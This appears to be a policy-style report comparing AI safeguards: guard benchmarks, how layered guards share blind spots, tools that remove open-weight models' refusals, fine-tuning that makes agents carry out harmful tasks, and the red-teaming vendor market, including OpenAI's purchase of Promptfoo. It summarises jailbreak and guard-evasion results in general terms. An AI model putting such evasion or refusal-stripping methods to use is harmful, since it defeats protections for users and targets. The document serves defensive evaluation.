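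Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) noted in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* that no comprehensive public benchmark had tested how the guards on the market handle realistic and varied attacks, so they built one called BELLS. According to the accompanying post of the same title, Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and LangKit performed significantly worse than recent general-purpose language models that the team had simply asked to classify the text. A deployer might therefore do better using a general model from one developer to monitor a model from another.

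Comparisons of safeguards should cover speed and price as well as accuracy, since a large general model may take longer and cost more per check than a small specialised one. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares 28 systems from 17 providers, including Lakera Guard, on detections, false alarms, delay and price. It describes existing benchmarks as "often vendor-biased".

A more recent study shows that an outside product can greatly reduce how often a weak model answers harmful prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI that estimates the probability of any judgement a programmer specifies. They used it to judge whether each prompt was harmful before the prompt reached a small Qwen model from Alibaba. On its own, the Qwen model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts. When Jev blocked every prompt it rated at least 50%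 likely to be harmful, that fell to 2.4%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2% to 10.8%, though these prompts came from a set that deliberately includes alarming words.

The improvement would be smaller with a model that already refused more. Most of the harmful prompts were also blunt, and Jev let through 0.4% of the blunt set but 7.5% of a subtler one. "Answered" means only that the model didn't refuse. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unguarded model's answers to harmful prompts, six were safe. Even so, this is the clearest evidence in these tests that a company with no connection to a model's developer can protect the model well.

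Outsiders can also bring knowledge that general guards lack. Pakzad's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai, which makes free software for swapping one guard for another. Native speakers of five languages, including Farsi and Pashto, rated models' advice to refugees, and the team turned the recurring mistakes into rules for guards. The guards often couldn't apply the rules. They approved claims they couldn't check, such as that an aid organisation existed, and gave different scores when the same rule was in Farsi instead of English. In a demonstration with 35 participants, giving the guard tools such as web search left 90% of verdicts unchanged, but the guard with tools caught a factual error that the guard without them had missed. Pakzad argues that guards get far less scrutiny than the models they govern.

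### Whether a second layer multiplies protection

The defence-in-depth argument is that a vendor's guard can be worth adding even if it is worse than the developer's safeguards, as long as it catches some of what they miss. People who make this argument often multiply the miss rates to estimate how much gets past both, which is valid only if their errors are independent.

Suppose two guards check the same requests, with miss rates m1 and m2. The share of harmful requests that both miss is

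m1·m2 + ρ√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two guards' misses. It is 0 if they miss independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same requests. For two guards with miss rates of 10%, the square root is 0.09, so with ρ at 0.5 they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%, compared with 1% if they were independent. The second guard then catches 45% of what the first lets through, instead of 90%. It is still worth having, but it roughly halves the misses instead of cutting them by a factor of ten.

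False refusals also add up, because a harmless request has to get past every guard. If their errors were independent, five guards that each block 5% of harmless requests would together block about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The total is lower when errors are correlated, because the guards block more of the same requests. Two guards with 5% rates would together block 9.8% of harmless requests if their errors were independent, but 7.4% if the correlation ρ were 0.5.

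The better the first guard is, the more harmless requests a second guard blocks for each extra harmful one it catches. In the medical example, Llama Guard let 14 of the 1,000 harmful requests through. If IBM's guard erred independently of Llama Guard, adding it would catch almost all of those 14 but would also block about 35,000 more harmless requests, or about 2,600 for each extra harmful one caught. A deployer could instead block only requests that two guards both flag. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service, again assuming independence, would then catch 454 of the 1,000 harmful requests and block 148 harmless ones.

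Li and colleagues' results also roughly measure how much two real layers overlap. They put OpenAI's moderation service in front of several models and counted unsafe answers to the 1,100 harmful queries. The service blocks 46% of those queries, so if its misses were unrelated to the models' misses, it should have removed 46% of each model's unsafe answers.

| Model | Unsafe answers without a guard | Expected with OpenAI's service if errors were independent | Measured |
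|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Med-V1 | 11.0% | 5.9% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 20.7% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 33.4% | 34.0% |

Multiplication works well for the two models that give the most unsafe answers but fails for the other three, probably because safer models already refuse the blatant queries that OpenAI's service blocks. The queries that still get unsafe answers are mostly well disguised, and the service misses those too. The Llama figure rests on only about 18 unsafe answers, but the pattern across the five models is consistent. It suggests that a weak outside guard adds least to the models that developers have trained best. Llama Guard, which blocks nearly everything in this set, cut unsafe answers to 0.1% or less for all five.

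The formula gives a ρ of about 0.36 for Qwen but only 0.12 for Llama, even though the service made no difference for Llama. When one layer misses far more than the other, ρ can't get close to 1, even if the worse layer misses everything the better one does. A buyer would learn more from the share of the first layer's misses that the second one catches.

By that measure, the answer filters in Unit 42's test did well, stopping between 8 and 13 of the 14 jailbreaks that the model didn't refuse. Checking twice with the same product worked less well in another part of Cognetti and Krishnamachari's study, where Jev passed or blocked the clear cases and then checked the model's answers to borderline prompts. The second check cut the share of harmful prompts answered from 6.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of harmless prompts refused from 1.6% to 4.0%. A single check with a better-chosen threshold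 let through 4.6% of harmful prompts at the same 4.0% refusal rate.

### Seven safeguards around one model

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) tested stacking most directly. It put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model that is easy to attack successfully. One was an external guard model with 8 billion parameters. The others were two probes, two filters for odd-looking text, an instruction that encourages the model to refuse, and a method that scrambles copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. An automated attacker that was given information about which defence it faced then made three attempts to get help with each of 100 harmful requests.

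The attacker succeeded in 74% of attempts against the model with no safeguards. Five of the safeguards made no measurable difference. The voting method cut the rate to 65%, and the external guard cut it to 3%.

The guard provided so much of the protection that the researchers also tested the other six layers without it. Multiplying the attack success rates for those six layers predicts that only 14% of attacks get through, which is too low partly because it counts the same model's refusals six times. A more careful prediction, which counts the requests that beat all six layers when each was tested separately, is 47%. Against the six layers combined, the attacker succeeded 57% of the time, a gap that is very unlikely to be chance. The best single layer had allowed 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by about 7 percentage points. On Llama 2, a more cautious model, the six-layer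 stack let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with a prediction of 1.3%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then asked why the safeguards failed together. They found that 71% of the overlap in failures came from the requests, because some are easier to get answered than others. Excluding the external guard, the correlation between any two safeguards' failures was between 0.49 and 0.65. When they ran the same attack twice on the bare model, with no safeguard, the two sets of successes had a correlation of 0.62, so correlations this high don't by themselves show that the safeguards share a weakness. This matters for the question of ownership because buying a guard from a different company doesn't change which requests the underlying model answers easily.

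Stacking safeguards raised false refusals more than the separate tests predicted. Vicuna refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts on its own. With the seven safeguards added one at a time, 60% of the prompts drew a refusal from at least one version, and the full stack refused 83%. The stack refused 23 prompts that no single safeguard had made the model refuse, because some safeguards changed the text that others then checked. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the stack refused 398. A company that bought its safeguards one at a time, based on separate tests, could end up with a product that refuses too much to sell.

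The external guard's 3% was also less reliable than it looked, because the first attacker reused a fixed stock of sentences that the guard recognised easily. A second attacker, a language model that rewrote its own requests, got past the guard in 19% of attempts, with about a thirtieth as many tries as the first.

These results come from single-message attacks on two small, old models. Most of the seven safeguards were weak, and only one was the kind of external guard that companies sell. The study is good evidence that adding layers can achieve very little, but it doesn't show how two strong guards from different makers would work together.

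### Whether different owners bring different errors

Guards from different companies often share base models or training data. According to Wu and colleagues, NVIDIA built its guard on Meta's Llama 3.1, which also underlies one version of Llama Guard 3. PolyGuard is based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Meta and Google both trained guards on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. A vendor that trains an open-weight model on public data may therefore miss the same requests as the developers' guards, even if it has no commercial tie to any developer.

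Guards built on the same base model can perform differently. On the prompts in *TRACE*, NVIDIA's guard had an F1 of 86% and Meta's guard on the same base had 73%, so the training added afterwards matters a great deal. Makers also choose different trade-offs. Google's ShieldGemma blocked too much, and several others blocked too little. But guards from different companies share some weaknesses. Simple codes defeated guards from every maker in *TRACE*, and Wikipedia passages misled both Meta's and OpenAI's models.

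Wu and colleagues' own benchmark shows how hard it is to avoid common origins between a benchmark and the guards tested on it. Guards built on Qwen models did best overall, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the base model matters. But a Qwen model was one of the three that supplied the labels, so these guards may have scored well partly because they tend to agree with it. Alibaba had also trained another of the guards on the collection that the harmful prompts came from.

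Using a different method may matter more for catching harmful text than having a different owner. Anthropic's probe and text classifier have the same owner but make different mistakes, because the probe reads the model's activations. An independent vendor can't read those activations, but it can choose an unusual base model, collect attacks from its own customers or use facts about the user that the developer never sees.

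Separate ownership helps more with failures that none of these benchmarks measure. A developer might loosen its safeguards to win back customers, a platform administrator might switch off the wrong filter, or someone might steal an account that the developer had approved for looser limits. In each case, a guard that another company runs under its own settings would keep working, even if it were no better than the developer's at spotting harmful requests.

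Anyone can measure how much different makers' guards overlap on text by downloading all 18 guards and the *TRACE* dataset, running them and counting how often each pair misses the same prompt. Wu and colleagues report only how each guard did alone. Vendors could test their own products on attacks that have already got past a given model's built-in safeguards, then publish the share their products catch and the harmless requests they block in the process.

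## Open-weight models, whose built-in safeguards can be removed

A model's own training is often its best protection, as it was in Unit 42's test. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove that protection by changing the model's trained parameters, or weights, just as the developer could.

### What the developer gives up

Suppose the insurer stops renting its model and runs an open-weight one on its own machines. The developer's server checks and account monitoring no longer apply, because requests never reach the developer. The downloaded model keeps its trained refusals only until somebody changes them. Any other safeguards are up to the insurer.

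*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer spot patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, and Z.ai, a Chinese developer that releases open-weight models. A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it can't recall them afterwards. Repairs also depend on users switching to the new version. Anthropic's retrained classifier for Fable 5 reached everyone within weeks, whereas if Meta published a safer Llama, the old copies would still work as before.

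Removing a model's refusals has become easy. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that a very small amount of extra training undid the safety training of 15 open-weight models. They included versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, according to The Stack, and stayed about as useful as before. *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026) describes a test in which the security company Alice altered six models with a free tool and sent them 110 dangerous requests. The original models consistently refused, while the altered versions answered 96% to 100% of the requests. NVIDIA's Nemotron went from refusing everything to refusing nothing, so its thorough safety training did not make its refusals harder to remove.

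Alice also worked with the Financial Times on tests of Meta's and Google's models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times report, says Financial Times journalists removed the safeguards from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes on ordinary hardware. An altered version of Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing card details. The tool's creator says people have used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total.

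Alice sells guardrails, so it benefits from alarm about missing ones. But Google didn't dispute the finding and called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment. Alice tested only whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would work. A small model that never refuses may answer questions about nerve agents confidently but wrongly. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* also measured capability, in Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Removing the safeguards exposed much more dangerous capability in the larger models, so the loss of safeguards matters more as open-weight models improve.

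### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Deployers can also damage the safeguards without meaning to. Many of them fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of their own work. Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, tested what this does to agents. They trained models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or of completing tasks by writing code, with nothing harmful in the data, and then gave them both ordinary and harmful tasks. These are the results for coding, before and after the extra training:

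| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8% → 71.8% | 43.4% → 66.1% | 15.2% → 2.6% |
| GLM-4 9B | 22.6% → 72.6% | 63.3% → 72.4% | 13.7% → 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.2% → 85.5% | 58.3% → 86.0% | 6.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

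Some of the extra harm probably comes from greater competence, since an agent that finishes more tasks will finish more harmful ones too. The Llama row suggests that competence isn't the only cause, because Llama got no better at the ordinary tasks yet carried out about 50% more harmful ones and almost stopped refusing.

The web results are harder to interpret. Llama completed 39 of 63 harmful web tasks, up from 15, and its refusals fell from 20 to 5. GLM and Qwen also completed many more harmful tasks, but their refusals rose slightly, from 2 to 3 for GLM and from 2 to 8 for Qwen. For those two, greater competence may explain most of the change.

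The last two models in the table are closed. OpenAI and Google let customers fine-tune them on the companies' own servers, so this kind of damage doesn't require open weights. But a developer that hosts the fine-tuned model can still check its traffic or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, the deployer may be the only party who knows about the retraining, and may also take on some of a developer's legal duties. Microsoft advises teams to test safety alongside performance whenever they adapt a model.

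Hahm and colleagues also tried to repair the damage. Their remedy, PING, starts the agent's response with a short phrase that makes it more likely to refuse a harmful task. One language model proposes phrases, and the system keeps those that best combine refusing harmful tasks with completing ordinary ones. They compared PING with two external guards on the retrained coding agents, and then combined them so that a task was refused if either objected:

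| Protection added | Harmful tasks refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful tasks refused, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| WildGuard | 12.2% | 26.9% |
| PING | 35.6% | 69.5% |
| PING and Llama Guard 3 | 38.8% | 71.8% |
| PING and WildGuard | 39.1% | 80.8% |

Adding WildGuard to PING did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks either model completed. It caught 37% of the harmful tasks that PING had missed on Gemini, but only about 5% on Llama. Even with the best combination, Llama still failed to refuse three in five harmful tasks. A deployer that has weakened a model's safeguards by retraining it shouldn't expect a guard to restore them.

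One advantage of running the model is that a deployer can write the first words of its response, which is how PING works. Hahm and colleagues couldn't do this with the closed models, so they added text to the end of the user's prompt instead. That was enough for Gemini in the coding test, but Llama's web agent refused 79.4% of harmful tasks with the added text in its response and only 14.3% with it in the prompt. Like a probe, this safeguard is available to anyone who runs the model.

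### The honest deployer and the attacker

The insurer has good reason to put a guard around its open-weight model, because a thief with a stolen password could defraud its policyholders, or a retrained agent could wreck its records. Even an imperfect guard will stop some of this harm, and the insurer can choose one from any maker.

The same thief could download the same model and run it at home. Nobody can make them install a guard, and if the model came with one, they could turn it off. The insurer's guard therefore protects the insurer and the people its assistant deals with, but not anyone the thief attacks with a private copy.

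Suppose half of all attempts to misuse an open-weight model go through products with safeguards, and the safeguards stop 90% of those attempts. Total misuse falls by 45% if everyone who is blocked gives up, but not at all if they all switch to private copies without safeguards. The actual reduction depends on how hard it is to switch.

Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports the view of an analyst at the security company Expel that, as of July 2026, hackers were more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, because open models still took considerable skill and computing power to run. But Tse and colleagues note that a capable team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Those users don't need the skill to remove the safeguards themselves.

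By the autumn, attackers were using open models. Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describe attacks since September with software that lets AI agents carry out a break-in. The Record's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* quotes the agency as blaming the spread of this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so some attackers were evidently getting past the developers' control over accounts without downloading a model.

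The Record's report doesn't mention anyone removing a model's safeguards, and the attackers may not have needed to remove them. The software was originally for red-teaming, and a model that helps honest security testers will often help a criminal who asks for the same thing. So the NCSC's account is good evidence that open models make attacks cheaper, but weak evidence about how much removing safeguards contributes.

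The agency also said that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. When the attacker controls the model, the targets are often the people best placed to stop the attack. Some targets will want open models too, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

### What the developer can do before release

The developer's strongest remaining safeguard is deciding what to release. Tse and colleagues advise developers to judge an open-weight model by what a well-funded attacker could get out of it after retraining, and so to set a lower limit on dangerous capability than for a closed model. They also ask how much the release adds to what people can already get elsewhere. Meta says little publicly about individual release decisions, but a person close to the company told the Financial Times that it holds back models that pose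 a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Removing a model's refusals gives users access to whatever dangerous knowledge it has, but a model that never learned how to grow a pathogen still can't explain how. Tse and colleagues call this filtering one of the most durable defences available, citing studies in which filtered models were far harder to retrain for harmful uses than models patched after training. They acknowledge that filtering doesn't help when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt or lets the model search for it. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can probably leave most of virology out of a coding assistant's training data without making the assistant much worse, but can't leave out programming, which makes up much of hacking.

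*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the evidence for durability. It argues that the best-known results reflect how the filtered model's parameters happened to be expressed, and that expressing an unfiltered model's parameters differently can make it look just as resistant. In a toy example, a model has a single weight w. A training step changes w by ηg, where η is the step size and g measures how much the error depends on w. Suppose we write w as 0.1 × v and train v instead. The error depends on v only a tenth as much, so v changes by 0.1ηg, and w changes by a tenth of that, or 0.01ηg. The model gives the same answers but appears to learn 100 times more slowly, although nobody has removed any knowledge from it.

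If the paper is right, filtering may do little to slow someone who has suitable material and wants to teach the model the missing knowledge. It would still help against people who only know how to remove refusals, and there are probably many more of them.

Attempts to make the refusals themselves harder to remove have gone less well. Tse and colleagues report that very little retraining has been enough to break leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers had tested such defences with different attacks and measures, which made it hard to tell how promising any defence was. *TamperBench* offers a common test and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models.

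Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model's score on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to exploit such flaws, rose from 24.4 for the previous version to 54.4. Z.ai gave trusted partners access first, as *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes, and launched a service that used the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. It published the weights on 28 August.

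A two-week delay is a useful head start for a company with a list of bugs to fix, but it gives everyone else little time. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who saw the delay as a sign that Chinese practice was maturing, though Concordia is Z.ai's partner on the framework. The same article says Z.ai had added screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the effects of the training are in the weights, while screening and monitoring apply only when people use the model through a service that runs them.

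Free guard models such as Llama Guard have the same limitation. Tse and colleagues say that anyone with the weights can trivially disable or bypass such add-ons, but that they still prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated attackers and give deployers something to build on. They are worth publishing to help honest deployers, as long as the developer doesn't count them when deciding whether the model is safe to release.

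### What hosting companies can do

Most people get open-weight models from a few websites, so those sites are an obvious place for outside control. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face whose refusals had been removed with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. A host can remove such models or restrict who downloads them, but it can't do anything about copies people already have. The developer of one tool for removing refusals told NPR that he was working to keep it available if the big sites took down the altered models.

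He objects that such takedowns would let a handful of companies decide what everyone else may ask, and that only the powerful would have unrestricted models. These models also have legitimate uses. NPR's interviewees mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. GitHub, which hosts the tool Alice used, told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks but allows code that could be used to develop malware, because such code has educational value. A stricter host would have to judge the purpose of thousands of uploads. It couldn't rely on the original developer's terms of use either, since people often upload altered versions without them.

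Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have more control, because they see the requests as well as the download. They can verify who their customers are, watch for abuse and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model does. These companies may become more important as models get larger. KIberblick gives the minimum for running GLM-5.3 as 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop, so many users will have to rent access to it, though a well-funded attacker can still buy the hardware.

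## OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo and the market for independent safeguards

Since 2024, larger companies have bought many of the independent vendors that sell AI safeguards. Most of the buyers sell security products, but on 9 March 2026 OpenAI, a model developer, announced that it would buy Promptfoo, a start-up whose software tests AI products for weaknesses, whether they run on OpenAI's models or its rivals'.

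### What OpenAI bought

Ian Webster began Promptfoo in his spare time while leading a team at the chat company Discord, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. Security scanners at the time couldn't detect when a chatbot had promised a customer something it wasn't authorized to give. Promptfoo tests the finished product by sending it messages as a user or an attacker would. When an attack works, the software records it, analyzes why it worked and tries a harder one. It tests for jailbreaks, leaks of private data and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read.

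The insurer from the earlier examples could use Promptfoo to simulate a policyholder who tries to get details of somebody else's claim. The insurer keeps its tests in a file that also names the model, so it can run the same tests on GPT, Claude or Gemini by changing one line.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, with 130,000 active each month and teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. They had a staff of 23. Promptfoo's project page says "Used by OpenAI and Anthropic", so OpenAI was buying a tool that one of its main rivals also used. Neither side disclosed the price. CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* and BusinessGhana's *OpenAI acquires Promptfoo to secure its AI agents* both cite the data company PitchBook for Promptfoo's earlier valuation, but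 the first gives about $119 million and the second $86 million.

OpenAI (2026) said it would integrate Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies that build and run agents. Automated attacks would be built into the platform, developers would find and fix problems while still building an agent, and Frontier would keep records of the tests for compliance staff. OpenAI also said it would keep developing the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo made a more specific promise about neutrality, saying the open-source tool would remain suitable for any AI model and keep supporting "a diverse range of providers". The newsletter TinyFish objected that nobody had announced a governance firewall between the open project and OpenAI's own product.

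### The tool since the purchase

So far OpenAI has kept the promise. In November, Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) listed Promptfoo as still free to copy and modify under the MIT licence, with a new release on 25 October. Promptfoo's *LLM Providers* lists current models from Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek. Eight entries on that list begin with OpenAI's name, and two are for Anthropic's own services. This is weak evidence of favouritism, because OpenAI has many products and Promptfoo's *Release Notes* show that at least two of the eight were there before the deal.

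A red-team run has three steps: generating the attacks, sending them to the product and grading the responses. According to Promptfoo's *Data handling*, the second step always runs on the customer's side, but for the other two, a customer with no OpenAI key or login uses Promptfoo's hosted service by default. That service receives a description of the product's purpose and, when it does the grading, the product's responses. A company testing an assistant built on Claude may therefore be sending Claude's mistakes to a service owned by OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.

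Customers can avoid this by following Promptfoo's *Grading results*, which shows how to give both jobs to another developer's model or to one on their own machine. A customer worried that an OpenAI grader might favor OpenAI's models could also have models from two developers grade the same responses, then read the cases where the grades differ.

In June 2026 OpenAI announced the end of Evals, its hosted testing product, and recommended Promptfoo instead. OpenAI's *Evaluate external models* shows that Evals could also test other companies' models, but it kept the tests on OpenAI's platform. Promptfoo customers keep their tests in their own files, which makes it easier to leave. OpenAI would be unlikely to move customers to Promptfoo if it had bought the tool purely to lock them in.

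OpenAI also sells large customers a managed service called OpenAI Red Teaming. OpenAI's *Red teaming* forbids customers to use the service to look for vulnerabilities in third-party code without OpenAI's written permission. The rule is a sensible precaution against hacking, but it also lets OpenAI decide whose code customers may examine with it. It is unclear how the service relates to Promptfoo, or how much of the promised work on Frontier OpenAI has finished.

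### The case for a tester inside the developer

Webster and D'Angelo sold Promptfoo because they expected to work "within the model and infrastructure layers" at OpenAI, which a start-up can't do when it sees only a product's responses. An outside tester can report that a certain kind of prompt injection works on a model, but a tester inside the company can pass thousands of examples to the people training the next version, who can fix the problem for every customer before release.

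OpenAI already attacks its own models with GPT-Red, an in-house AI hacker. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection and considered it too effective to release. An independent vendor could also build a powerful attacker, but selling it widely would give criminals access to it. A developer can get most of the benefit without selling its attacker. But outsiders can't use GPT-Red to check how much GPT-5.6 improved.

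Built-in testing also reaches teams that would never buy a separate tool. TinyFish, though critical of the deal, argues that most teams skip red-teaming because it sits outside their normal work. It gives no figures, but a built-in tool can find more faults overall, even if it is less effective, because more teams use it. Suppose 100 teams each have one serious fault in their product. If 20 teams use a separate tool that finds 80% of faults, they find 16. If 80 use a built-in tool that finds 60%, they find 48. The built-in tool also spares each team a second contract and the work of integrating another supplier's software.

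A developer is a reasonable owner for tests that find bugs but a poor one for tests that rank models. OpenAI has good reason to want the tests to work, since Frontier's early customers include Uber and the insurer State Farm, and an agent that leaked their data would hurt OpenAI's sales. The conflict of interest is stronger when the tests would help a customer choose a rival or when the results are embarrassing enough to publish. OpenAI gains from finding and quietly fixing a fault in its model, but it loses if a fair comparison shows that Claude has fewer faults.

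### Vendors bought by security firms

Security companies had been buying AI security vendors for some time before OpenAI bought Promptfoo. The prices below come from Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On*, which counts eight such deals in 18 months, worth more than $2 billion in total.

| Vendor | Buyer | Announced | Reported price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | About $500 million (estimate) |
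| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | About $300 million (approximate; terms undisclosed) |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | $260 million |

Companies have continued to buy independent suppliers of safeguards. In February 2026, SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) listed Varonis's purchase of AllTrue for $150 million and Palo Alto Networks' agreement to buy Koi for a reported $400 million. Agent Security Index compares six commercial red-teaming platforms. Zscaler, Anaconda and CrowdStrike have each bought or agreed to buy one of them, though CrowdStrike had not yet completed its deal for Dreadnode as of November.

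These deals differ in kind from OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo. Lakera's guard still screens models that Check Point doesn't sell, so Check Point has no particular reason to want GPT to look safer than Claude, but OpenAI does. Lakera therefore remains independent. Promptfoo, like Meta's Llama Guard, is independent only when it checks another company's model.

The sale of a safeguard supplier to a security firm can still leave customers worse off. Forrester expects the new owners to build prompt filters and agent controls into the firewalls and other suites that their customers already use. That is convenient for those customers, but a company that wants only the AI protection may have to buy the whole suite. Forrester advises customers to ask whether the protection will be sold separately or in a bundle.

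Free tools are an alternative for companies that don't trust any of the sellers, but model developers own most of the popular ones. In Agent Security Index's comparison, four of the five red-teaming tools with the most GitHub stars belong to companies that train models: OpenAI, NVIDIA, Tencent and Microsoft. Anyone may copy their code and develop it separately, which limits how much an owner can abuse its control. TinyFish points out that Promptfoo's 248 contributors and its standing with large companies would be much harder to replace. A copy would also lack the hosted service that generates and grades the tests.

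### What it costs to leave

Lock-in, the cost of switching suppliers, affects customers of both developers and vendors. Suppose the insurer pays $400,000 a year for Model A and finds that Model B would do the same work for $300,000. It has written dozens of rules about what its assistant may do and hundreds of tests to check them, and a day of staff time costs it $1,000. The work of switching might look like this:

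| Days of work | Change model, with the old developer's safeguards | Change model, with a vendor's safeguards | Keep the model, change vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rules | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rebuilding the tests and their grading | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Rerunning the tests and resetting thresholds | 20 | 15 | 20 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $15,000 | $100,000 |

If the insurer relies on the developer's own safeguards, switching to Model B would cost as much as it saves in the first year. Model A's developer could therefore charge a third more than its rival that year without losing the customer. With a vendor's safeguards, the insurer would recover the cost of switching in about eight weeks. It would still need to rerun the tests, because Model B may refuse different requests. A guard that added little to a model that refuses often may matter much more with one that refuses less.

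If the vendor charges $60,000 a year, however, and its product saves the insurer $85,000 on each change of model, the savings cover the fee only if the insurer changes model at least once every 17 months or so. The insurer may also get a better price from Model A's developer by showing that it could leave, even if it never does. A small firm that expects to use one model for years might reasonably take the free safeguards that come with it.

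In the last column, the vendor has leverage over the customer. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* show how useful features can create this leverage. In 2025 the company added a persistent audit history, charts of risk over time, and libraries where security teams store their policies. The longer a customer uses these features, the more policies and records it leaves behind if it switches vendors.

OpenAI (2026) told customers affected by the closure of Evals to recreate their tests by hand in Promptfoo, check any automated graders before relying on them and expect some scores to change. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer called cboisen reported being unable to find a promised button for exporting tests in runnable form. According to a reply, the available export contained past results but not enough information to run the tests again. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals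 Shutdown*, warns of a worse outcome, in which the old tests stop running but a customer's release software keeps approving new versions as if they had passed the tests.

Plain, documented files make it easier to leave a vendor. Langfuse, a rival testing company, has published a guide to moving from Promptfoo that gives direct equivalents for test cases and most grading rules. Langfuse has an interest in making the move look easy, but it concedes that its own product has no equivalent of Promptfoo's red-teaming. A customer that wants to be able to leave should therefore ask for its rules, tests and logs in a form that another product can use, and try the export before signing.

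### The vendors' own conflicts of interest

Independent vendors have no model to protect, but they sell guards and tests, and they sell more when customers are worried. When Check Point announced the Lakera deal, it called AI "an entirely new attack surface" that companies must protect if they want to succeed. Alice and Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 had similar motives for the tests described earlier. Their findings may be correct, but vendors have little reason to publish a study showing that customers don't need their products.

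Many vendors also sell both tests that find weaknesses and products that protect against them. Lakera offers Lakera Red, which looks for weaknesses before a product's release, and Lakera Guard, which blocks attacks afterwards. Promptfoo's reports recommend guardrails for the faults its tests find, and its large customers can pay by the number of red-team tests they run. A vendor paid per test earns more from a thousand narrow tests than from a hundred well-chosen ones. TinyFish recalls a similar arrangement in accounting, where more than half of what Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was for work other than auditing.

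Vendors usually test their own products too. CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera* repeats Lakera's claim to detect over 98% of threats, with false alarms below 0.5%. Those numbers mean little unless the customer knows which attacks Lakera used. Simple codes defeated even the best guard in the *TRACE* tests, so a vendor could honestly report very different results for the same product depending on the attacks it chose. Lakera Guard did worse than general-purpose language models in the BELLS tests.

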